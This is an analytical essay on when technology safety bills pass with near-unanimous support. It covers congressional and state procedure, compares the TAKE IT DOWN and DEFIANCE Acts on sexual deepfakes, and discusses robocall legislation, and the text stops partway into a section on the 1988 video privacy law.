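# When technology safety bills pass with near-unanimous support, and what this predicts for frontier AI law

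## How bills pass with almost no opposition, and how often

Technology safety bills would require companies that make digital products to prevent harm or repair it afterward. How these bills fare in Congress and the state legislatures varies widely. In April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, by 409 votes to 2. In 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3, but the House let it lapse without a vote. Other bills with wide public support never reach a vote in either chamber.

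The difference matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that develop them, because legislators are now considering safety bills for those companies too. Judging such a bill's chances requires knowing what a near-unanimous vote is evidence of, which depends on how legislatures choose what to vote on.

### What counts as near-unanimous passage

A bill passes near-unanimously when each chamber approves it with at least 90% of the votes cast in its final vote, by unanimous consent, or by an uncontested voice vote, in which members call out aye or no and nobody records their names.

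A unanimous committee vote involves a few dozen members at most, and it only makes the bill ready for the floor. A bill can pass one chamber by a wide margin and still not become law, as the Kids Online Safety Act did. The chamber that passed a bill can also stop it later. Hawaii's Senate approved a ban on assault weapons by 20 to 5 in March 2025 but, when the bill returned, voted 13 to 12 on April 30 to send it back to committee, which ended it for the year. A bill is enacted once both chambers have passed the same text and the president or governor has signed it or failed to stop it, and this requires no wide margin. Speed is a separate measure, the time from introduction to enactment. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so a bill that became law in four months may be the third attempt at the same idea.

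Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A private right of action lets harmed people sue, rather than leaving enforcement to the government alone. A duty of care legally requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

### How a bill travels through Congress

A member introduces the bill, and it goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. If the chair does nothing, the bill stays in committee until the Congress ends, and nobody has to vote against it.

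In the House, the Speaker, the majority leader and the Rules Committee then decide which bills reach the floor. They almost never let through a bill that most of their own party opposes. When a bill passes even though more than half of the majority party votes against it, political scientists call it a majority roll. Shor and Kistner (2023) report in *Comparing Leviathans* that rolls made up fewer than 0.5% of Congress's final votes on bills between 2013 and 2021. *Describing the Data*, an online chapter on legislatures, reports 41 rolls in the House from 1991 to 2018, or 0.6% of final-passage votes.

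House leaders usually bring up contested bills under a special rule, a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate and needs a simple majority. They bring up bills with broad support under suspension of the rules, a faster procedure that limits debate, allows no floor amendments and needs two-thirds of those voting. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025) describes how the House used this procedure in 2023–24. The chair of the main committee generally settles with the majority's leaders whether and when to use it. A floor manager then moves to suspend the rules and pass the bill. A manager from each party controls 20 minutes of debate, though debate averaged about 12 minutes in those two years, and most speakers support the bill. The House then votes once on the combined motion.

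Any bargaining over a bill's text has to happen before the motion to suspend the rules. Half of the suspension measures of 2023–24 reached the floor with wording that differed from the introduced version, and the House decided on the new wording and on passage in a single vote. The House can take up a bill this way even if the committee has not reported it.

A bill can pass under suspension of the rules without near-unanimous support. In March 2024 the House used this procedure to pass a large spending package by 286 to 134, with 68% in favor. Republicans held the majority, but more of them voted against the package than for it.

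The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. A senator can also announce an objection beforehand, which is called a hold. After an objection, supporters can still try the slow route, which *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) describes as a lengthy process of filibusters and finding 60 votes for cloture, the motion to end debate. Floor time is scarce, and a leader may not want to spend days on a bill that matters to few colleagues, even if many would vote for it. The Senate's floor record for March 25 (U.S. Senate, 2026) shows both routes. A cloture motion failed with 54 votes for and 46 against, while senators took a bill for a Medal of Honor monument out of committee, amended it and passed it, all by unanimous consent.

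If the chambers pass different texts, they must settle the differences before the bill goes to the president. Members can avoid most of these steps by attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill, which is one that Congress expects to enact every year, such as the defence bill. The proposal can then become law without a vote of its own.

### How often bills pass, and by how much

Bills usually reach the House floor under suspension of the rules. The table compares the figures for 2023–24 with those for 2021–22 from the Congressional Research Service's companion report, *Suspension of the Rules* (2025).

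| | 2021–22 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures on the House floor | 1,106 | 1,032 |
| Of these, under suspension | 783 (71%) | 681 (66%) |
| Voice votes on suspension motions | 226 | 447 |
| Recorded defeats of suspension motions | 10 | 9 |
| House bills under suspension | 607 | 545 |
| Of these, bills that the Senate also passed | 175 (29%) | 172 (32%) |

Leaders choose bills that they expect to win two-thirds of the vote, and across the two Congresses the House rejected only 19 of 1,464 suspension motions, about 1.3%. Whether a bill has a lopsided recorded tally depends partly on whether a member requests a roll call, so a bill that passed by voice may have had as much support as one that passed 409 to 2. Voice votes settled 77% of suspension motions in 2019–20, 29% in 2021–22 and 66% in 2023–24. Members demanded far more roll calls in 2021–22, when pandemic rules granted them automatically.

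Most of these bills stop in the Senate. Volden and Wiseman followed every House-passed bill that reached it in the three Congresses from 2017 to early 2023, more than 700 in each. In each Congress, 28% became stand-alone laws. Another 7% became law as part of larger packages in the first of the three, and 12% did in the last. Between 56% and 61% died without any Senate action, not even a hearing. Few bills cleared a Senate committee and then died on the Senate floor, and their number fell from 54 to 24. A bill that passes the House 400 to 10 can therefore still have a better-than-even chance of getting no action in the Senate.

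Bills that become law usually have wide support. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* reports that more than 80% of laws since 2012 won majorities of both parties. Of the dozen or so most important laws of each Congress, 64% had the support of a majority of the minority party, and 90% had the support of at least a tenth of it. Laws that one party passes alone, such as the 2017 tax cuts, are unusual but get much of the attention.

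An earlier count on the same measure covered laws enacted from 1973 to 2016. The researchers took each law's first recorded passage vote in each chamber and calculated the share of the minority party that voted for it. They excluded later votes on compromise texts between the chambers, which tend to draw more support, so their method was more likely to find partisanship. Even so, in every Congress of the period, an average of more than 71% of the House minority voted for each law, and the average did not fall as the parties grew further apart. The researchers also listed 254 priorities that majority parties had announced since 1985. The parties obtained nothing on 49% of them, and the laws they did pass usually had the other party's votes.

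In these figures, a law with 60% of the minority party behind it counts as bipartisan, though it may still fall well short of 90% of the chamber. Most laws also have no roll call to count. Clinton and Lapinski (2008), in *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994*, compared all public laws from that period with the voting record and found a recorded House vote for only 11.9% of the bills signed into law. Since members seldom let a bill they oppose pass by voice vote, studies of recorded votes probably understate agreement on the average law.

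Few AI bills become law. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, searched the government's bill-status files from the 114th Congress, which began in 2015, to the present 119th. Of 82,967 bills, 558 had titles that matched AI terms, and 14 of those (2.5%) became law. This figure covers every kind of AI bill, including research funding, but misses AI provisions inside defence bills and other packages. It also counts a House bill and its Senate twin as two bills, though at most one can become law, and it includes bills from the 119th Congress, which had not finished. The true rate for AI proposals, as opposed to AI bills, must be higher, but nobody has counted how much higher.

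Le and colleagues also tested ways to predict whether a bill would be adopted, using 99 AI bills from Congress and elsewhere whose outcomes were known. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on the adopted bills with its accuracy on the failed ones. A language model given the bill's text scored 0.80, while a rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. The sample is small and the records of how the bills were chosen are incomplete, but the result fits the evidence above that where a bill is pending can matter more than what it contains.

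### The same pattern in the states

State legislatures pass a far larger share of their bills, although estimates vary with the method. *How Predictable is Your State* (2018), which studied a million state bills, found that 41% got some floor action in the average state. LexisNexis, which sells bill tracking, puts the average passage rate at about 20% per two-year cycle in *Why Some State Legislatures Pass More Bills*. The rate is below 5% in Minnesota and Missouri and above 60% in Utah and Idaho.

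State legislatures pass bills by margins as wide as those in Congress, or wider. The closest match to the congressional count comes from the Washington Senate Democrats' *nearly 96 percent of bills passed in 2024 received bipartisan support* (2024). A party caucus has an interest in that headline, but its figures allow a stricter test. A majority of Republican legislators voted for 308 of the 381 bills that cleared both chambers, or 81%, which is almost exactly the congressional rate.

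According to the Guide to the Utah Legislature's *floor votes*, at least 90% of those voting took the same side in 77% of House votes and 79% of Senate votes in 2025, and under 2% of votes failed. A bill has to reach 90% in both chambers to count as near-unanimous. If each bill had one vote per chamber, between 56% and 77% of bills met that standard, so near-unanimous support is typical in Utah.

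Full unanimity is rarer. The Colorado Sun (2024) found that 525 of the 705 bills introduced in Colorado in 2024 passed. Of those, 70 became law without a vote against, while only 17 passed on a straight party-line vote. In Virginia, most floor votes in 2025 were unanimous, according to VPAP's *A Look at Close Votes* (2025). Michigan's House, by contrast, had 19 unanimous votes in 2023, the fewest since 1849, according to MIRS's *2023 fewest unanimous house votes since 1849* (2023). That year, a slim new majority was trying to move quickly, and a Freedom Caucus objected to most new government activity. A 95% vote is therefore routine in Utah's legislature but was unusual in Michigan's, so a forecaster should compare a bill's margin with what is normal for its chamber.

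### What selection does to the margin

Leaders can produce these margins by choosing which bills get a vote, even when legislators disagree about most bills. Suppose members introduce 100 bills, of which 40 have the support of 95% of the chamber and 60 have 55%. If every bill came to a vote, all would pass, but only 40% of the votes would be lopsided. If leaders scheduled only the bills that could reach two-thirds, every vote would be lopsided without any member changing an opinion.

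In California, most bills that fail are stopped before a deciding vote. CalMatters (2024) traced the 2,403 bills that died in the legislature's 2023–24 session. A majority voted no on 25. The appropriations committees shelved 1,045 on the "suspense file", where they hold bills that would cost the state money and sometimes bills that are just awkward. Committee chairs never gave a hearing to 668, authors withdrew 364, and most of the rest stalled after a first hearing. The governor vetoed 189 bills. Nationally, in Shor and Kistner's dataset of just over a million state bills from 2011 to 2023, the median bill died without any vote.

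Blair and Leonard (2025) found that 98% of the roughly 94,600 votes in Hawaii's 2025 session were yes. Colin Moore, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, told them that bills meet little opposition because "if there's disagreement, they're killed ahead of time". Jarrett Keohokalole, who chairs a Senate committee there, disputed part of this, saying that there is less backroom dealing than people think and that most bills are necessary, boring business on which members agree. Both accounts could be right, but better evidence for the role of gatekeeping comes from Cox, Kousser and McCubbins, as summarised by Shor and Kistner. In two states that changed their rules on agenda control, the majority party was defeated more often when bills were guaranteed a committee vote, and a floor vote if they passed committee. More conflict therefore reaches the floor when leaders lose the power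 to hold bills back.

Scholars have argued over how much this distorts the record. *The Importance of Legislative Voting Procedures* treats the process that produces roll calls as a possible source of bias, and quotes a well-known reply by Poole and Rosenthal that for Congress the worry is "logically correct but empirically irrelevant". They may well be right for their own purpose, which was to place members on a left-right scale. But their reply doesn't help much with judging a bill's popularity by its margin, because the bills that never came to a vote are missing from the comparison.

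Members' habits widen the margins further. Matt LoPresti, a former Hawaii representative, said the penalty for voting no was losing one's own bills. Lauren Matsumoto, the House minority leader there, complained that members are "presumed a yes" and are counted in favour if they do nothing. In California, not voting has the same effect as voting no. LAist reported that Democratic legislators there each cast fewer than nine no votes on average in 2025, out of about 2,200 chances, and missed close to 100 votes on bills. Because the 90% test counts only votes cast, a California bill can meet it without a single no vote even when many members did not vote. The number of members who did not vote should therefore appear beside the tally.

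Wide support also doesn't guarantee a floor vote. CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* describes a bill with 22 co-authors from both parties in a Senate of 40, probably enough to pass it on the floor. But it died in the Public Safety Committee, where four Democrats did not vote and nobody went on record against it. If those four had let it through, it might well have passed by a wide margin and been counted as a consensus bill.

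Lopsided votes are normal among the bills that leaders bring to the floor, partly because leaders choose which bills to bring. It is harder to predict which bills will get that far. That depends on the people who can quietly stop a bill (a committee chair, a party leader or, in the Senate, any single member) and on what would persuade each of them to let it proceed.

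## Two bills on the same harm: the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act

Congress has recently considered two bills about sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. The TAKE IT DOWN Act created federal crimes and required websites to remove such images on request. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed both without an objection. The House passed the first almost unanimously but had not voted on the second by early December 2026. The bills address such similar harm that the harm cannot explain the House's different treatment of them. They differ in their remedies, their sponsors, the companies that support them and the people who control their path through the House.

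### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law

Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her school used an AI app to make fake nude images of her and posted them to Snapchat. Francesca Mani was also 14 when boys at her New Jersey high school did much the same to her. Both later campaigned for a federal law against sexual deepfakes (realistic synthetic images of real people). Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post that by April 2025 hundreds of apps could make such images in seconds, and that some advertised on Instagram against its rules.

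According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*, nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and 30 explicitly covered sexual deepfakes, though penalties varied and prosecution was uneven. In 2022 Congress had also let victims sue people who publish such images. The new bill's sponsors thought lawsuits were impractical for many victims because they are slow and expensive, and it is often unclear who published the image. Omny Miranda Martone, a campaigner who had been targeted by deepfake abusers, told the news site The 19th that every victim Martone had spoken to wanted the image taken down.

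Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the Senate in June 2024. María Elvira Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, led the House version. The Senate passed the bill unanimously that year, and congressional leaders added it to the December spending package meant to keep the government open. Elon Musk campaigned online against the package, President-elect Donald Trump also rejected it, and Congress passed a shorter one without the bill. Musk was objecting to the package as a whole, and his company X endorsed the bill, though Axios later wrote that he had helped "tank it at the last minute". The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

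Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act the same month. Republicans now controlled both chambers, and Cruz chaired the Senate committee that handled the bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on February 13. On March 3, Melania Trump, the First Lady, joined Cruz and other supporters at a roundtable on Capitol Hill. Berry spoke there, as did Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina legislator whose 17-year-old son killed himself in 2022 after a blackmailer enticed him to send nude images. Republican support strengthened after the event, according to Oremus. Berry then attended President Trump's address to Congress as the First Lady's guest, where he promised to sign the bill.

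In April the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill almost unanimously, after its Republican majority voted down amendments from several Democrats. House leaders brought the bill to the floor on April 28 under suspension of the rules, and it passed 409 to 2, with 22 members not voting. Zweifel-Keegan and Bushey point out in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the House text was identical to the Senate's, so the chambers had no differences to reconcile. Trump signed the bill on May 19, 2025, four months after its reintroduction and eleven months after Cruz and Klobuchar first announced it.

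### What the law does and who endorsed it

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers authentic images and synthetic ones that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. Consent to making an image does not count as consent to publishing it. Publishing such an image carries up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and up to three when the victim is a minor.

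A second part of the Act applies to platforms, broadly meaning websites, apps and online services that host their users' material. Platforms must give people a way to request removal, and must take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress gave them a year to prepare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, and the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The Act also protects platforms from liability when they remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. It does not let victims sue, so a victim whose request goes unanswered can only complain to the FTC.

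The Senate Commerce Committee counted more than 120 organizations that endorsed the bill. They included Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, TikTok, Snap and X, the dating companies Bumble and Match Group, the trade group TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce. The Fraternal Order of Police and several groups that work with victims of sexual abuse also endorsed it. Oremus credited the support of leading technology companies with "clearing its path toward passage" and noted that several earlier attempts to regulate social media had lacked that support.

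No company appears to have published its compliance costs. Platforms need people and software to receive requests, judge them within two days and find copies. The extra expense was probably modest for the largest companies, which already had rules against this material and ways to report it. An experiment on X suggests that speed depended mostly on the company's priorities, and that X could already meet a 48-hour deadline when the law gave it a reason to. According to Hindi (2026), researchers including a team at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own nudity policy. X removed every image in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks.

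Indicator, a publication about digital deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the duty took effect in May 2026. It found some way to report synthetic intimate images on all of them except Apple. A reporting form is evidence that a company has started to comply, but not of how quickly or accurately it handles requests.

### The objections

Two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, cast the only votes against the bill. Massie called it a slippery slope and ripe for abuse. Civil liberties groups had been making that argument in more detail for months.

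They worried most about false notices. Lia Holland of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, compared the bill to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, under which platforms remove material when someone reports it as infringing, and predicted that people would use the new law to get rid of lawful content they disliked. The law gives platforms a reason to comply with such requests, because they risk a penalty for leaving up an image they should have removed but not for removing a lawful one in good faith. It also lacks two safeguards found in the copyright law, which lets the person who posted the material contest its removal and makes people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages. An article in Tech Policy Press that supported removal also warned that such systems are prone to abusive requests, and urged companies to publish more about how they handle complaints.

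The sponsors replied that the bill was narrow. It punishes only knowing publication, permits good-faith disclosure to the police, and covers a synthetic image only if it looks real. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, thought the bill was well crafted to survive a First Amendment challenge. These answers are fairly strong on the criminal offence but weaker on removal, because a person can get a lawful picture taken down without a prosecution by sending a request that a hurried reviewer accepts.

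Another objection was that a messaging service that encrypts its users' messages so that it cannot read them would have to weaken the encryption to find and delete an image. The bill's backers said they meant it to apply only to public-facing forums, which eased some of the concern before the vote. But when enforcement began, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the duty to remove images likely applied to messaging platforms and that nobody yet knew how broadly the FTC would interpret it.

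Critics also feared selective enforcement. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, said that a partisan FTC could use the law as a political weapon. Trump had strengthened that fear by joking that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was. Democrats worried that the agency might do too little, since it had lost staff and Trump had removed two of its commissioners.

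Every Democrat who voted on the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28 voted yes, although some had tried to amend it three weeks earlier. They couldn't try again on the floor because the House considered the bill under suspension of the rules. The 409 to 2 vote therefore shows that almost nobody wanted to be on record against the bill, but some who voted yes may still have been unhappy with the text.

### Enforcement since May 2026

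The criminal provisions took effect as soon as Trump signed the Act. James Strahler, an Ohio man, became the first person convicted under it when he pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes a long campaign of harassment with real and AI-generated images, some of them showing children. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Given the Act's maximum terms, these other charges probably account for most of the sentence. But Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes, so the federal offence filled a gap.

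In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which lobbied for the Act, counts these as the first domain seizures under it.

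The removal duty has produced less so far. The FTC (2026) opened a complaint website on May 19, after sending reminders to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X. It also wrote to 12 "nudify" websites, which generate nude images from photos of clothed people. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the agency accused them of offering no way to request removal and did not name them publicly. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gave each site 48 hours to get in touch about a plan to comply. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline. The agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act.

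Six months of letters cannot show whether the critics were right. There is no public count of false notices, and no sign yet of the political prosecutions of platforms that Branum feared. Some early evidence supports the other possibility, that the law does little about the worst sites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared forum sections devoted to deepfakes with other sections of the same sites and found that deepfake activity persisted despite these shocks. One of the sites offered no formal way to request removal and appeared to ignore requests under the Act. But the study came out in February 2026, before platforms had to comply with the removal duty, so it cannot measure the duty's effects.

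### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act (Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits) would extend the 2022 right to sue so that it clearly covers sexual deepfakes. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, sponsored it in the Senate. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, leads it in the House with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican.

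The DEFIANCE Act would let a victim sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it, if that person knew or recklessly ignored that the victim had not consented. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim actual damages, including the defendant's profits. The victim would have ten years to sue after discovering the image or turning eighteen, whichever is later.

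When the sponsors of the DEFIANCE Act sought a quick Senate vote in June 2024, Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, argued that the bill was too broad and that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The Senate passed it the following month, but the House let it lapse. The Senate passed it again on January 13, 2026. Weeks earlier, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had been publicly generating images of women and children stripped down or in bikinis, as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn describe on the technology blog Techdirt. The scandal may have helped the sponsors get the Senate's attention, but it can't have been essential, because the Senate had already passed the bill without it.

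The bill then went to the House, which has left it at the desk without referring it to a committee. House leaders could call a vote at any time. In July 2026, four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were blocking it to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential run in 2028. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026), which relays the report, adds that the House version had nearly 60 cosponsors from both parties. Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called it a "very important piece of legislation" but confirmed that no committee action was coming. Lee spoke of "growing concern" and said that nothing of the kind should stop a vote. A week later, Ocasio-Cortez gave the same explanation as the anonymous sources, according to *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in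 Congress* (DeFrank, 2026).

Supporters tried again after the midterm elections. On November 17, Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are online, stood outside the Capitol and asked the House to vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*). She cited research finding that 83 of the 156 women in the current Congress appear in such images, a figure repeated in Open Magazine's *‘Over 50 Million Impacted’*. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, noted that day that the House had still not taken up the bill, and it remained at the desk on December 2. Semblen had found eight members of Congress who had spoken for the bill in their own words and none who had spoken against it.

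Some of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's critics support the DEFIANCE Act. The Center for Democracy and Technology endorsed an earlier version in 2024 because it expected the bill to do little harm to valuable speech. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* calls the bill a model for AI legislation and says its passage depends only on whether Speaker Mike Johnson schedules a vote. The DEFIANCE Act has stalled despite having less visible opposition than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed.

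### What separates the two

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Criminal penalties, and removal within 48 hours of a request | Damages from people who make or share the images |
| Enforcement | Justice Department and FTC | Victims, through lawsuits |
| Lead House sponsor | Salazar, a Republican | Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat |
| White House | The First Lady campaigned for it, and the president promised to sign it | No comparable campaign |
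| Technology companies | Meta, Google, Microsoft, X and others endorsed it | OpenAI supports it, but no comparable list of platforms does |
| House committee | Energy and Commerce approved it | Judiciary had no action planned in July 2026 |
| Latest Senate passage | February 2025, unanimous | January 2026, unanimous |
| House vote | 409–2 | None |

Both campaigns put named victims in front of legislators. Any help the DEFIANCE Act got from the identifiable victim effect, the claimed tendency to do more for a named person than for a statistical group, was not enough to bring it to the House floor, even after it passed the Senate unanimously.

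The DEFIANCE Act's right to sue is a plausible reason for the two bills' different outcomes, since such rights often divide lawmakers and Lummis objected on that ground. But the Senate passed the bill without objection in July 2024 and again in January 2026. It would mainly allow lawsuits against the people who make and spread the images. A separate bill from Durbin and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would expose platforms to more lawsuits over child sexual exploitation, and Mollenkamp reports that it is in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. Although the Durbin-Hawley bill has not become law either, its progress suggests that a right to sue doesn't rule out bipartisan support, at least in the Senate.

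White House sponsorship helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act and may explain how quickly it moved in 2025. But it can't be the whole reason House leaders accepted the bill, because they had already agreed to put it in the December 2024 spending package, almost three months before the First Lady's roundtable.

The companies' influence on the two bills is hard to judge. Platforms had a direct stake in the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it regulates them. They had less reason to take a position on the DEFIANCE Act, which is aimed mostly at individuals, so their silence on it is weak evidence of opposition. Whether companies accept a law also depends more on its terms than on the harm it addresses. X endorsed removal on request, but in July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology. Masnick, a critic of Musk, thinks xAI has a good case because the law is far too broad.

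The evidence about House gatekeepers is the most direct, since people close to the negotiations described a motive and Jordan confirmed that nothing was moving. But the sources were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, and House leaders have not publicly given that motive. The House also ignored the bill in 2024, when Ocasio-Cortez's presidential prospects were a more distant concern. Some members may also feel that Congress dealt with the problem by passing the first law, but that cannot explain the House's inaction in 2024 either, because the law had not yet passed.

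The two bills differ in at least five ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Ocasio-Cortez's sponsorship looks like the most likely obstacle to the DEFIANCE Act in 2026, and the right to sue may be a second. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's history allows a somewhat cleaner comparison. Essentially the same proposal, with the same lead sponsors and remedy, failed in December 2024 as part of a large package and passed four months later on its own. By then the First Lady supported it and Republicans controlled the Senate, so its separation from the package was not the only change. But opinion on the issue had hardly changed, and the first failure had little to do with deepfakes.

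If the House does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the DEFIANCE Act's supporters will have to reintroduce the bill and start again. If the same text then passed the House under a different lead sponsor, that would strongly support the gatekeeper explanation. If it stalled again under a sponsor whom House leaders had no reason to deny a win, the right to sue would become the more likely cause of the bill's failure.

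## How to judge whether the harm is concrete and its victims identifiable

The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act address the same harm, so comparing them cannot show how much the kind of harm affects a bill's chances. Comparing bills on different harms can help, as long as the comparison separates whether the harm is concrete from whether its victims are identifiable, which people often treat as one question.

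A harm is concrete when it has already happened, people know what caused it, and a statute can name the act responsible. A victim is identifiable when a particular person can tell legislators what happened to them. The teenagers who campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act met both tests, but a case can meet only one. Millions of people can suffer the same illegal act without any of them becoming publicly known as a victim. Bereaved parents can testify about a chatbot while the company that made it denies causing the death.

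### Why it helps to have one actor to blame

Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022), first published in 1989, is a standard account of how people turn misfortunes into political problems by telling stories about their causes. Stone distinguishes four kinds of story. In an intentional story, someone knowingly caused the harm. In an inadvertent story, someone acted on purpose but did not want or foresee the harm. In a mechanical story, a machine, or a person acting like one, carries out what others designed or trained it to do. In an accidental story, nobody is responsible.

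Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, gives examples of each type of causal story. Cigarette manufacturers that kept selling tobacco after receiving evidence of its dangers fit the intentional story. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, a federal law meant to close gaps in school achievement, fits the inadvertent story because it led schools to teach to the test and neglect art, history and music. Officials who apply a rule rigidly instead of using their own judgment are a mechanical cause, and a hurricane is an accident.

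An intentional story makes a bill easier to write because it supplies the main parts of a prohibition, which are the actor, the forbidden act and the state of mind. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal section, for example, punishes people who knowingly publish certain images. With an inadvertent or mechanical story, the drafter has to decide how much care a company should have taken, or require it to look for problems. Critics can dispute any such standard as too vague or too costly. With an accidental story, a legislature can do little except pay for relief and preparation.

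Blaming one actor also makes a bill easier to support. Hardly anyone will lobby for the right to make scam calls, and a member who votes against punishing the callers will have to justify that vote. But a company whose product did harm as a side effect can reply that it meant well, that the product helps far more people than it hurts, or that a customer misused it. Legislators who find these replies reasonable can defend voting no.

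The facts don't always settle which story applies. When Hawaii sent out a false warning of an incoming missile in 2018, the direct cause was human error, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. Campaigners for new laws usually push the other way, from accident toward intent, and the tobacco example suggests that they need evidence that the company knew of the harm. For forecasting, which story is correct matters less than which one most legislators already accept.

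### Robocalls: a daily nuisance with no famous victim

The TRACED Act of 2019 (Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence) targeted illegal automated phone calls, many of them scams. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, which passed it 97 to 1 on May 23, according to the Office of Senator John Thune (2019). Route Fifty's *President Trump Signs Law to Curb Unwanted Robocalls* (2020) reports that the House passed a separate bill by Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, 429 to 3 in July, and that negotiators merged the two in November.

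On December 4, the House passed the merged text 417 to 3 under suspension of the rules. LegiScan's *Pallone-Thune TRACED Act* (2019), which reproduces the roll calls, shows 10 members not voting. The Senate agreed to the House text by voice vote on December 19, and President Trump signed it on December 30. The bill easily met the test for near-unanimous passage, winning 99% of the recorded votes in each chamber.

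Robocalls were a very concrete harm. Most people with a phone had received them, and the worst were already illegal, so the drafters did not have to invent an offense. The Act gave regulators more time to find and fine the callers. It also required the Federal Communications Commission to make phone companies adopt call authentication, which checks that a call comes from the number it displays (Social Security Administration, *President Signs S. 151, the Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement*, 2020). Phone companies therefore had to help stop the calls, although the scammers were the ones blamed for them.

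Support for the robocall bill did not depend on a particular victim. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Congress Approves Bill to Crack Down on Scam Robocalls* (2019) attributed the result to "nearly universal loathing" of the calls and noted that nobody audibly dissented in the final Senate vote. Almost anyone, including legislators, could have testified about robocalls, so one person's testimony could not have added much.

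The TRACED Act is good evidence that a bill can pass almost unanimously without a well-known victim, but weaker evidence that a concrete harm is enough. People had hated robocalls for years, and earlier efforts to stop them had failed, so the harm was just as concrete when Congress did not pass such a law. Concreteness may have made the wide margin possible, but it can't explain why the bill passed in 2019 rather than earlier.

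### One judge's video rentals

In September 1987, during the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearings on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, the Washington weekly City Paper published a profile of Bork based on a list of 146 films his family had rented from a video store. Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican on the committee, brought up the article at a hearing on September 28. *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 1988) records his remark that it seemed "more real than anything I know about the right to privacy".

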